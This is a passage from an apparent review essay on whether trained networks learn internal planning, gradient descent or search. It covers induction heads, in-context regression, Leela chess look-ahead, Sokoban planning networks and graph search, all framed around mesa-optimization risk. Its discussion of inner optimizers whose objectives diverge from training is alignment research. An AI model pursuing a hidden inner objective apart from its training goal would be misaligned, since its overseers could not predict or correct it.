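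The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. "Bathed in a golden" already suggests "light", so the last few words could explain Maar and colleagues' result. Hanna and Ameisen also found some preparation over short phrases. Their test left the first line visible and the push in place, which could have hidden a weak effect of the wording. Together, the results suggest that pretrained models shape some of a line to suit its rhyme, but they don't show that most models plan the ending from the start of the line.

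The smaller models also seem to represent mostly the sound of the coming rhyme rather than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to make a couplet end specifically in "night" or "light", but could change the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. This fits nostalgebraist's view that exact words soon become unpredictable.

### Lookahead or search

A network that writes "an" because it represents "accountant" is choosing a word based on one it has yet to write. People who thought transformers could do this were right on that narrow question. There is less evidence from pretrained models than from finished assistants, but it supports the same conclusion.

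Search would also require the network to compare candidates and keep the best. In the closest case, Haiku had two possible endings available, "rabbit" and "habit", and used "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". But the experiment doesn't show that the network worked out a possible line for each ending and compared them. The word "carrot" and the sound of "grab it" both suggest "rabbit", so the network may simply have picked the word with the strongest association. Better evidence would be a couplet in which the most obvious rhyme leads to an awkward line, and the network drops it for a less obvious one before the line begins. Neither the work on Haiku nor the two studies of open models found anything like that, let alone Maxwell's beam search.

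Maxwell was most worried about a general mechanism that a network could reuse in other domains. The results favour the view that networks learn a collection of separate tricks. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with common and useful cases. The same Qwen-3 models that handled "an" well were much worse at choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the upcoming noun in that task. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the rhyming effect to two attention heads, which contributed little when the model answered questions.

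Larger models might develop something more unified. Every model in these two studies has fewer parameters than GPT-3, and both studies found that planning improves with size. However, better planning need not mean more search. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) found that on planning problems, what it calls operational ability rose steeply with model size, while the ability to explore the many combinations of possible states hardly changed. Models can reason about these problems in writing, so the finding is only indirect evidence about a single forward pass.

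Pretraining may also do little to encourage planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen cite a suggestion by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan that a model is penalized little for failing to prepare for a word, because training supplies the correct preceding token anyway. Commenters on Maxwell's post had made a similar point. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text would make it continue from its mistakes. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of rhyme planning in models with further training. But the pretrained Qwen-3 models did better on "a" and "an", so further training doesn't improve every kind of lookahead.

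## Evidence on whether transformers learn by internal gradient descent

David Krueger remarked that GPT-3's few-shot learning looked like mesa-optimization, but this was a guess, because nobody had examined the inside of the network. In 2022, researchers began to study how transformers use the examples they read. They found a mechanism in language models that copies earlier patterns. They also found a mechanism in small networks, trained on numbers instead of text, that fits a simple model to the examples by something close to gradient descent.

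### Induction heads

Each attention layer contains several heads, which run the attention step side by side with their own queries, keys and values. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text reaches "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the pair works as follows:

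1. At "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer has already copied in the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer looks for earlier positions that came straight after a "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. The later head copies "Dursley" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The later head, called an induction head, does the same with random tokens that never appeared together in training, so it applies a rule rather than recalling a stored phrase. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Potter" appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

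Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic examined 34 transformers at many points in their training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads, which need two layers, and never learned much in context.

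Two interventions make it unlikely that the link between induction heads and in-context learning is a coincidence. The researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token, which lets a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models then learned in context, and two-layer models did so earlier in training than before. The researchers also removed individual heads from small trained models. In the models with only attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

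The case is weaker for large models. The largest had 13 billion parameters. The researchers had no removal experiments for models of that scale and only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. Other mechanisms that combine two layers might have formed at the same time. Still, some induction heads in the largest model did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

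Olsson and colleagues reported that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers." An induction head looks through the text for the best match, so it searches in the trivial sense that John Maxwell had allowed for attention. But it only chooses among positions in existing text, using a fixed kind of match. Olsson and colleagues still thought in-context learning was an obvious way for hidden optimization to occur in future models.

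"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports measurements that complicate Abram Demski's expectation that larger models would learn more in context. Average loss fell by about the same amount between the 50th and 500th tokens in a two-layer model as in the largest one. Large models predicted better throughout, but gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. This measure averages over ordinary text, so it could miss improvements on the few-shot tasks that Demski had in mind.

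Induction heads are also evidence that gradient descent can find a mechanism whose parts depend on each other. The later head has nothing to match until the earlier one supplies it, yet training reliably finds the pair. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed this in a simplified transformer with a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space, and found that only three of these account for the induction head's emergence. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. A search over plans would have many more interdependent parts than an induction head.

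### Fitting a line to the prompt

A model that answers "14" after "4 → 8, 10 → 20, 7 →" must be doing more than copying, since 14 appears nowhere in the prompt. To study such cases, researchers used linear regression, where the examples follow a rule of the form y = w · x and the learner has to work out w.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on this task alone. For each prompt, they drew a random w with 20 components, listed inputs with their correct outputs, and had the network predict each output from the preceding pairs. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the trained network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The standard method, least squares, chooses the w with the smallest total squared error and needs 20 examples to get the answer exactly right.

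The network can't have done this by remembering rules from training. It was trained on 32 million rules, but using the closest one would still give an error of about 0.2. In another run with only 10,000 different rules, the closest would give an error of about 0.5, yet the network did about as well. It had evidently learned a method for fitting new rules, although we can't tell which method from its accuracy.

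In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared methods on prompts with too few examples to determine the rule, because the methods disagree in those cases. Suppose the only example is the input (1, 1) with output 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit it exactly, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 0. The usual form of least squares picks the smallest weights, (1, 1), and predicts 1.

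When inputs had eight components, the method that best matched a network depended on its depth. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent or of ridge regression, and looked for signs of such a calculation in a trained 16-layer network. A probe could recover the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its output, from around layer 7, and the fitted weights from around layer 12. A textbook calculation would produce them in the same order. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

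When they added random noise to the outputs, the network matched the best possible predictor, which averages the predictions of every possible rule, weighted by each rule's probability given the examples. In this setting, the average equals the prediction of the single rule that minimises the ridge objective. Demski's weather forecaster, which works out which known pattern holds, would therefore give the same answers here as an optimizer that minimises an error, and telling them apart would require examining the network's internals.

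### One gradient step in one attention layer

In December 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. The derivation is short. Let the prompt contain N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, and let the inner model predict w · x. Its loss is

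L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the gradient of this loss is

(1/N) · Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the gradient is −(1/N) · Σ yᵢxᵢ. A step of size η in the opposite direction gives

w = (η/N) · Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x_q is

w · x_q = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q)

Attention can compute this sum directly. Each example's input serves as its key and its output as its value, while the new input serves as the query. The layer multiplies each value by the match score between its key and the query, adds up the results and scales the total by η/N. This requires linear attention, which uses the match scores as they are. Ordinary attention first applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

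With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.4, the first example contributes 2 · (1 · 3) = 6 and the second contributes 4 · (2 · 3) = 24. Multiplying the total of 30 by 0.4/2 = 0.2 gives 6, which is correct for the rule y = 2x. This is the same prediction that gradient descent gives after one step moves w from 0 to 2, but the layer computes it directly, without needing to store w.

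With softmax, the match scores of 3 and 6 become weights of about 5% and 95%, and the layer returns 0.05 · 2 + 0.95 · 4 ≈ 3.9. This is close to the behavior of an induction head, which finds the most similar earlier input and returns what followed it. Without further rescaling, such a layer can't return a value outside the range of outputs it has been given.

To test whether training finds weights that implement gradient descent, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression prompts. After they corrected for scale, its weights matched their construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer's errors rose together with those of gradient descent. If the examples above were (2, 4) and (4, 8), for instance, gradient descent with the same step size would predict 24 instead of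 6.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps to speed up progress. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, published the following year, argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. This makes little difference to the question of mesa-optimization, since both methods iteratively reduce an error. It matters more that networks with softmax and the other standard components matched the construction less well.

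The construction also assumes that each input shares a token with its output, which isn't true of ordinary text. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to merge each pair in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. The merging resembles the first half of an induction head, which also copies information between neighbouring tokens.

### An optimizer trained only to predict

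All of these networks had trained on the kind of problem that the researchers later tested. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, came closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. Each element was a list of numbers, and in the simplest task the next one was

sₜ₊₁ = W*sₜ + noise

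where W* is a matrix that rotates or reflects the list. The researchers drew a new W* for every sequence, so a network could not store the answer in its weights and had to work out the rule from the sequence so far.

In the trained networks, early attention layers joined each element to the one before it, producing training pairs (s₁ with s₂, s₂ with s₃, and so on). Later layers reduced the squared error of a linear model on those pairs and improved the conditioning of the problem so that fewer steps were needed.

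A single layer of linear attention matched one gradient step almost exactly. The evidence for standard transformers was less direct. Probes predicted the next element better from later layers than from earlier ones, as they would if the network were optimizing gradually. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks also fell with sequence length almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the researchers' algorithm. This agreement is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks.

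The networks could then do few-shot regression without further training, but imperfectly. Given the prompt "1, 2, 2, 4, 3", a person would pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and answer 6. A network that pairs every element with the next also pairs 2 with 2 and 4 with 3. The multiplier that best fits all four pairs is 26/25 = 1.04, so the network would answer about 3.1. The inputs in the experiment were scattered around zero, which made the false pairs less harmful, and errors still fell as examples accumulated. Training a separator token to put between examples improved the results considerably.

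This is a small, harmless case of a problem Hubinger and colleagues had warned about. The inner objective suited the training sequences, and the network kept minimising it competently on a task for which that objective was slightly wrong.

Von Oswald and colleagues called the process mesa-optimization, citing the 2019 paper, and defined it as constructing a learning objective inside the forward pass and then solving it through optimization. The 2019 definition partly covers this, because it counts learning algorithms as optimizers that search through possible parameters, but it also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. In the single-layer case, the network computes a weighted sum that equals a gradient step. It never calculates the error it is reducing or compares two values of w, and the objective appears only in the derivation. The term fits networks that take several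 steps better.

The larger difference is that the 2019 paper's main concern was systems that choose among actions or plans, whereas this process adjusts a model that makes a prediction. The 2023 paper presented its result as a "concrete toy model" and acknowledged that its sequences were far from language.

### Doubts about real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the regression experiments show what transformers can do but give little support to claims about models trained on text. Training a network only on regression prompts directly rewards it for learning regression. The work on sequences partly addresses this objection, since those networks only predicted the next element. But every task they were given could be solved well with least squares, which isn't a good way to predict most sentences.

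One of their objections to the construction itself is that the scaling factor η/N depends on the number of examples. If the prompt in the worked example repeated both pairs, the sum would double to 60, and a layer that still multiplied by 0.2 would output 12. A real model would somehow have to adjust for this. They also calculated that the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, while the matrices of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, are far denser. This objection is less persuasive, because many denser pairs of key and query matrices have the same product and would compute the same thing.

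Changing the order of the examples is a cleaner test. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so it gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions changed noticeably, and more than when they trained the model on the examples one after another. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent but not some other inner optimizer, since earlier tokens in a transformer can't use information from later ones, and von Oswald and colleagues had noted that stacking their construction under this restriction yields a different, less efficient algorithm.

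Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's answers after reading up to eight examples in its prompt with its answers after gradient descent on the same examples. The answers differed in accuracy and in which words the model considered likely. On AGNews, a set of news stories to sort by topic, training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and training on 512 gave 69%. Learning from the prompt generally worked better than gradient descent when there were few examples. The researchers suggested that the model may recognise the task and apply what it already knows, much as nostalgebraist had argued about GPT-3 and arithmetic.

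This is good evidence that in-context learning isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the model. It is weaker evidence against a small inner model of the kind in the regression experiments, which exists only in the network's activations. The researchers tried updating parts of single layers as a stand-in for such a model, but they couldn't test every part and left the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

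An inner learner may also be temporary. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained networks on artificial tasks that could be solved either from the prompt or from information stored in the weights. The networks first learned to use the prompt, then gradually switched to their weights, while the training loss kept falling. A 2025 follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that the strategy that replaced in-context learning used both the prompt and the weights. This strategy competed with in-context learning, but it shared some of the same mechanisms and had helped in-context learning emerge.

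Gradient descent can build an inner learner and later replace it with a better predictor. Language models may be less prone to this, because new text always contains names and patterns that no model could have memorised. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the measured amount of in-context learning stayed level for the rest of training.

### An objective about the prompt

Krueger was right that next-token prediction can produce a learning process inside a network, even one with few layers. The sequence experiments show this happening without any reward for actions. They don't show that GPT-3 worked this way, and the induction head is still the best-supported mechanism in language models.

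Even where the inner optimizer is real, its objective concerns only the current prompt. In the worked example, only changing w can reduce the errors, so influencing the world would not help. The process predicts that the next number will be 6, but nothing in the objective favours making it 6.

Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. A least-squares learner could be part of such a system, since an agent that plans needs to learn how its surroundings behave. But the agent would also need preferences about those surroundings and a way to choose outputs for their effects, and fitting the examples in a prompt provides neither. Rohin Shah's complaint about the bandit experiments therefore still applies, because a network can learn very well from its recent inputs without searching for ways to bring about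 an outcome.

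## Evidence on whether trained networks search

Fitting a rule to the examples in a prompt is very different from searching for a way to bring something about. *Searching for Search* (2022), written by NicholasKees and janus at Conjecture, an AI safety company, asked how to recognise this second kind of process inside a transformer. They wrote that when they look at a system and ask whether it is doing search, "we realize that we don't really understand the question".

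### What would count as finding a search

They complained that the concept was too vague to test. The 2019 definition has clear examples, such as a chess program that works through a tree of moves, but is little help in less obvious cases. A broader definition, under which an optimizing system is one that reliably ends up in a small set of states from many starting points, covers too much. It includes an image classifier, which nobody worries about, because the classifier gives millions of different photographs the single label "cat".

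NicholasKees and janus suggested asking how a process narrows down its options. Like Wentworth, they thought constraints could do much of this narrowing. A chess player might look for threats before looking for moves, because any plan that ignores a serious threat will fail. A network that searched among constraints might never represent a complete candidate move, so an experimenter who looked only for candidate moves would miss the search.

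A transformer's fixed depth and separate weights for each layer restrict the forms a search could take. Transformers seem to form a guess in early layers and refine it in later ones. NicholasKees and janus speculated that a network might alternate between the two kinds of search, using its current guess to find a constraint and the constraint to improve the guess. They also thought a general search would need a separate component to hold the target, and that researchers could look for this component. They allowed that transformers might have only a large collection of heuristics.

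They proposed experiments that train transformers on tasks such as mazes and chess. They warned against relying on probes, since a probe that seems to detect whether the king is safe might instead detect how many pieces are left. Changing a network's activity and watching the effect is a better test, but a negative result rules out only the format the experimenter looked for.

*Searching for Search (old)*, a set of unfinished notes from the same project, ranks tasks by how "searchy" they are. Climbing a hill with a single summit takes no search, because every step upwards leads towards the summit. Reversing a cryptographic hash can only be done by search, and solving a maze is somewhere in between. According to the notes, a task also favours search more strongly if even a little search is better than none, as in chess.

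### Look-ahead in a chess network

Vendrov and a commenter had disagreed about whether AlphaZero's network searches internally when it plays without its tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token. The researchers ran it without the engine's tree search, so it had to choose each move in a single forward pass. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

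The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves but a smaller version of the network doesn't, chosen from 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. Each puzzle comes with the best line of play, in which the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply.

If Leela looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the third. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move. They then copied the network's activity at one square from the changed board into its run on the original. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's destination, copying the activity at the most sensitive remaining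 square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to take 50% to 37%.

One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, cut the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

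This is good evidence of look-ahead, at least in hard positions. Jenner and colleagues avoided calling it search, because they examined only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the network's activity at the third-move square of one line often made it more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that Leela scores both first moves partly by what would follow them, which is much of what a small search does. It doesn't show that a separate step compares the two lines, because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that weakens one line tends to strengthen the other. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far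 ahead as the seventh, and could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

Leela learned from chess games and never saw ordinary text, but its training resembled next-token prediction. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network learned to match the move choices of a tree search, with a cross-entropy loss. Leela therefore predicts a planner, much like the imagined model in the forum discussions that learned to predict a chess program's moves. The inference that a model trained to predict a planner will itself plan holds up fairly well in this case. But the case is favourable, because every move in Leela's training data came from a search, whereas very little text is produced that way.

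Sandmann and colleagues also found that Leela doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. They read off which move the network would have chosen after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but below a quieter move in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were all still present, but the last layers favoured safe play. When the researchers pushed the network's activity towards less cautious play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. Look-ahead and heuristics evidently coexist in Leela, and the heuristics sometimes determine the move even when look-ahead supports a different one.

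### Extra time to think in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network on the game by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of how boxes move. The network runs through its three layers three times before each action, for a total of nine sequential layers of computation.

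Because the network carries its state forward, researchers can give it more computation before it moves by making it stand still. Six extra steps at the start of a level, which add 54 layers of computation, let it solve an additional 4.7% of levels. Waiting longer, up to 16 steps, slightly reduced the benefit. The extra computation helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where pushing a box onto a nearby target too early is a mistake.

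The network sometimes gained time by walking in a circle, even though every step carried a small penalty. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues considered the evidence conclusive that the network had a plan that caused its actions. They had much less evidence that it searched, since they couldn't find several plans represented at once or anything that chose between them.

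In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design. For each square, they used probes to read off the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These directions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the routes became more accurate while the network waited. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

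To test whether these routes guided the network, the researchers built levels with a short path and a long one. The network normally took the short path. When they altered the activity in its last layer to mark the short path as unused and point towards the long one, the network walked the long path in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

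*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. It reports that certain parts of the network's state represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a given square. The learned weights extend these pushes one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights through which the routes compete, both stayed active.

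Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer, and it fits the 2019 definition better than anything found in a language model so far. It builds candidate routes, gives them something like scores and keeps the best. These scores differ slightly from its training reward, because the reward penalised every step and the scores don't record a route's length. The network usually picks short routes anyway, because they connect to the target first.

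The Sokoban result is weaker evidence for the 2020 argument than the Leela result. The Sokoban network was trained with rewards for its actions, so looking ahead had an obvious benefit. It is also recurrent, and Vendrov had accepted that recurrence might make reusable search more likely. However, Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban player that isn't recurrent, so recurrence may help without being necessary.

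### Picking a maximum and finding a way through a maze

Hanna and Ameisen found that language models prepare for some later words, but their tasks didn't require the models to compare many options. An informal experiment in 2024 tested comparison more directly by asking GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo to name the candidate with the highest score. Each candidate was a list of digits and a position in the list, and its score was the digit at that position. For example, the third digit of 3, 2, 1 scores 1, the first digit of 2, 1, 3 scores 2, and the second digit of 2, 3, 1 scores 3.

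GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did far better when they could write out their steps. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo couldn't do the task at all, and GPT-4-turbo had some success only if the instructions came before the list of candidates. When the instructions come first, a model can compute each candidate's score as it reads the list, using the same weights each time. When they come last, it has to score every candidate in the last few positions, which may require a separate copy of the scoring machinery for each candidate.

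That partly explains why transformers might find internal search difficult. But GPT-4-turbo had almost as much trouble finding a single candidate's score when the instructions came last, so comparing candidates may not have been the main obstacle. The experiment took one day, the prompts were not carefully tuned, and both models had training beyond text prediction.

NicholasKees and janus considered mazes a natural test for search, and researchers can give a transformer a maze as text by listing which squares connect. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on such descriptions and could reconstruct the whole maze from a network's activity at a single token. Spies and colleagues (2024) worked with mazes of up to 7 × 7 squares in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. *Do LLMs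 Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the network's internal map affects what it does. A network could use such a map to search, but the map's presence doesn't show how the network finds its route.

### Graph search in one pass

A graph is a set of points with connections between some of them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, then extracted the algorithm the networks had learned. For every point in parallel, the network keeps a set of the points reachable from it. If A's set contains B and B's set contains C, a later layer can add C to A's set.

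Sets that merge in this way can grow very quickly. If their reach doubles with every layer, ten layers cover 1,024 steps. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs whose points are up to 3^L steps apart. A fixed number of layers therefore limits this kind of search less than it first appears to.

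Whether this counts as search again depends partly on the definition. The network finds everything within reach and does not need to score one route against another. Vendrov might well have put it near Gauss-Jordan elimination, at the least search-like end of his scale, while Wentworth would probably have counted it as search if it worked on a wide enough range of problems.

Learning the method is harder than carrying it out. Saparov and colleagues found that their transformers had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs, and that adding parameters didn't solve the problem.

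Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many dependent steps language models can learn to take in a single pass. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model is given the connections in scrambled order, along with the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on the path from the centre to that end. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections. Each model they trained was given paths of only one length.

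An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch managed paths of up to three steps, as did Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model with several thousand times as many parameters. GPT-4o and the larger Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off, reached seven from examples in the prompt. These figures are generous because Xu and colleagues counted any result reliably better than guessing as a success.

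For comparison, eight layers would be enough for 3⁸ = 6,561 steps in the simplified design that Ye and colleagues analysed. The designs differ, but the gap suggests that finding the method is a bigger obstacle than having enough layers. Models trained on five-step paths could go on to solve some with eight steps, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps from the start never did better than guessing.

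The loss explains much of this. With five branches, a model that guesses among the centre's neighbours has a loss of log₂5 ≈ 2.3 bits. A model that traces the path back from the end but stops one step short still has to guess, so its loss is just as high. Hubinger and colleagues had said that search would need a path of small improvements leading to it, and this task has no such path. In earlier work, Saparov and colleagues included easy problems alongside hard ones, and small transformers then learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

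Even the successes aren't clear cases of comparing alternatives. The small transformer seemed to work backwards from the end of the branch, along a route with no forks. Its three steps measure the length of the chain of reasoning it learned, but they are little evidence of how many options it can weigh.

### Arithmetic by many rules

Branwen had suggested that the simplest model to predict sums correctly would eventually be one that does arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that language models use a collection of heuristics for arithmetic instead of one general procedure. For instance, some units favour answers in a certain range, and others favour answers with a certain pattern of digits.

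For 47 + 38, one such rule might favour answers between 80 and 89, and another might favour answers that end in 5. Only 85 satisfies both. A model that works this way can answer sums that were not in its training data, so it isn't just recalling memorised answers, but it has no step equivalent to carrying the one.

Addition doesn't require search, so this isn't direct evidence about planning. But it weakens the compression argument, because addition has a short, exact algorithm and training still produced a patchwork. If gradient descent doesn't find the compact method for addition, then the compactness of general search is, by itself, a poor reason to expect gradient descent to find it.

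### Search in written steps

Language models can search much further when they write out their steps. Xu and colleagues trained models to write each step back from the end of a branch, and the models solved 20-step paths after only 20 training updates.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to produce long written reasoning before they answer. The models learn to try an approach, notice a mistake and go back, and they do this routinely. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that corrects itself in this way. This can be search in an ordinary sense, with the candidates and the checks stated in the text.

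A reasoning model that searches in its written output doesn't settle whether pretraining builds a search inside the network. In 2020, people were arguing about what a network trained only to predict text might compute before each token, where nobody could read it. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which provides the incentive to plan that pretraining seemed to lack.

Training on written search can still move some of that search inside the network. Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed the writing. Afterwards, the network could solve six-step paths in a single pass, at least on graphs with two branches. But Saparov and colleagues found that writing out the steps didn't let their small transformers learn to search larger graphs.

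### Search where shortcuts are few

Vendrov had made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, where he thought a network would learn to search. Results from chess and Sokoban broadly support this. In chess, Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in positions they had chosen because a weaker network failed on them. As the Sokoban network trained, extra thinking time became more useful on hard levels but less useful on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned better heuristics for the medium levels.

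Star graphs fit his exception badly. They offer no shortcuts, and on longer paths the networks guessed. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) similarly reports that transformers learned almost perfectly which points connect in a grid, but struggled with graphs made of separate chains. This is probably because a network can take a shortcut on a grid by giving the points something like coordinates and comparing those, while separate chains have no such simple layout.

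Ye and colleagues found that the difficulty of the training examples also affects which method a network learns. Training on graphs within the network's capacity favoured the exact method, while training on graphs beyond it favoured a crude rule based on how many connections each point has. When the researchers trained networks only on graphs within their capacity, the networks learned the exact method.

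Even without shortcuts, then, a network will learn to search only if the search fits in the network and a partial version of it helps. Chess meets the second condition, as the Conjecture notes pointed out, because looking one move ahead is already better than not looking ahead. Ordinary text contains problems of every difficulty, so it may provide some of the small steps toward search that star graphs lack. But it is also full of shortcuts, and most words are easy to predict without comparing plans.
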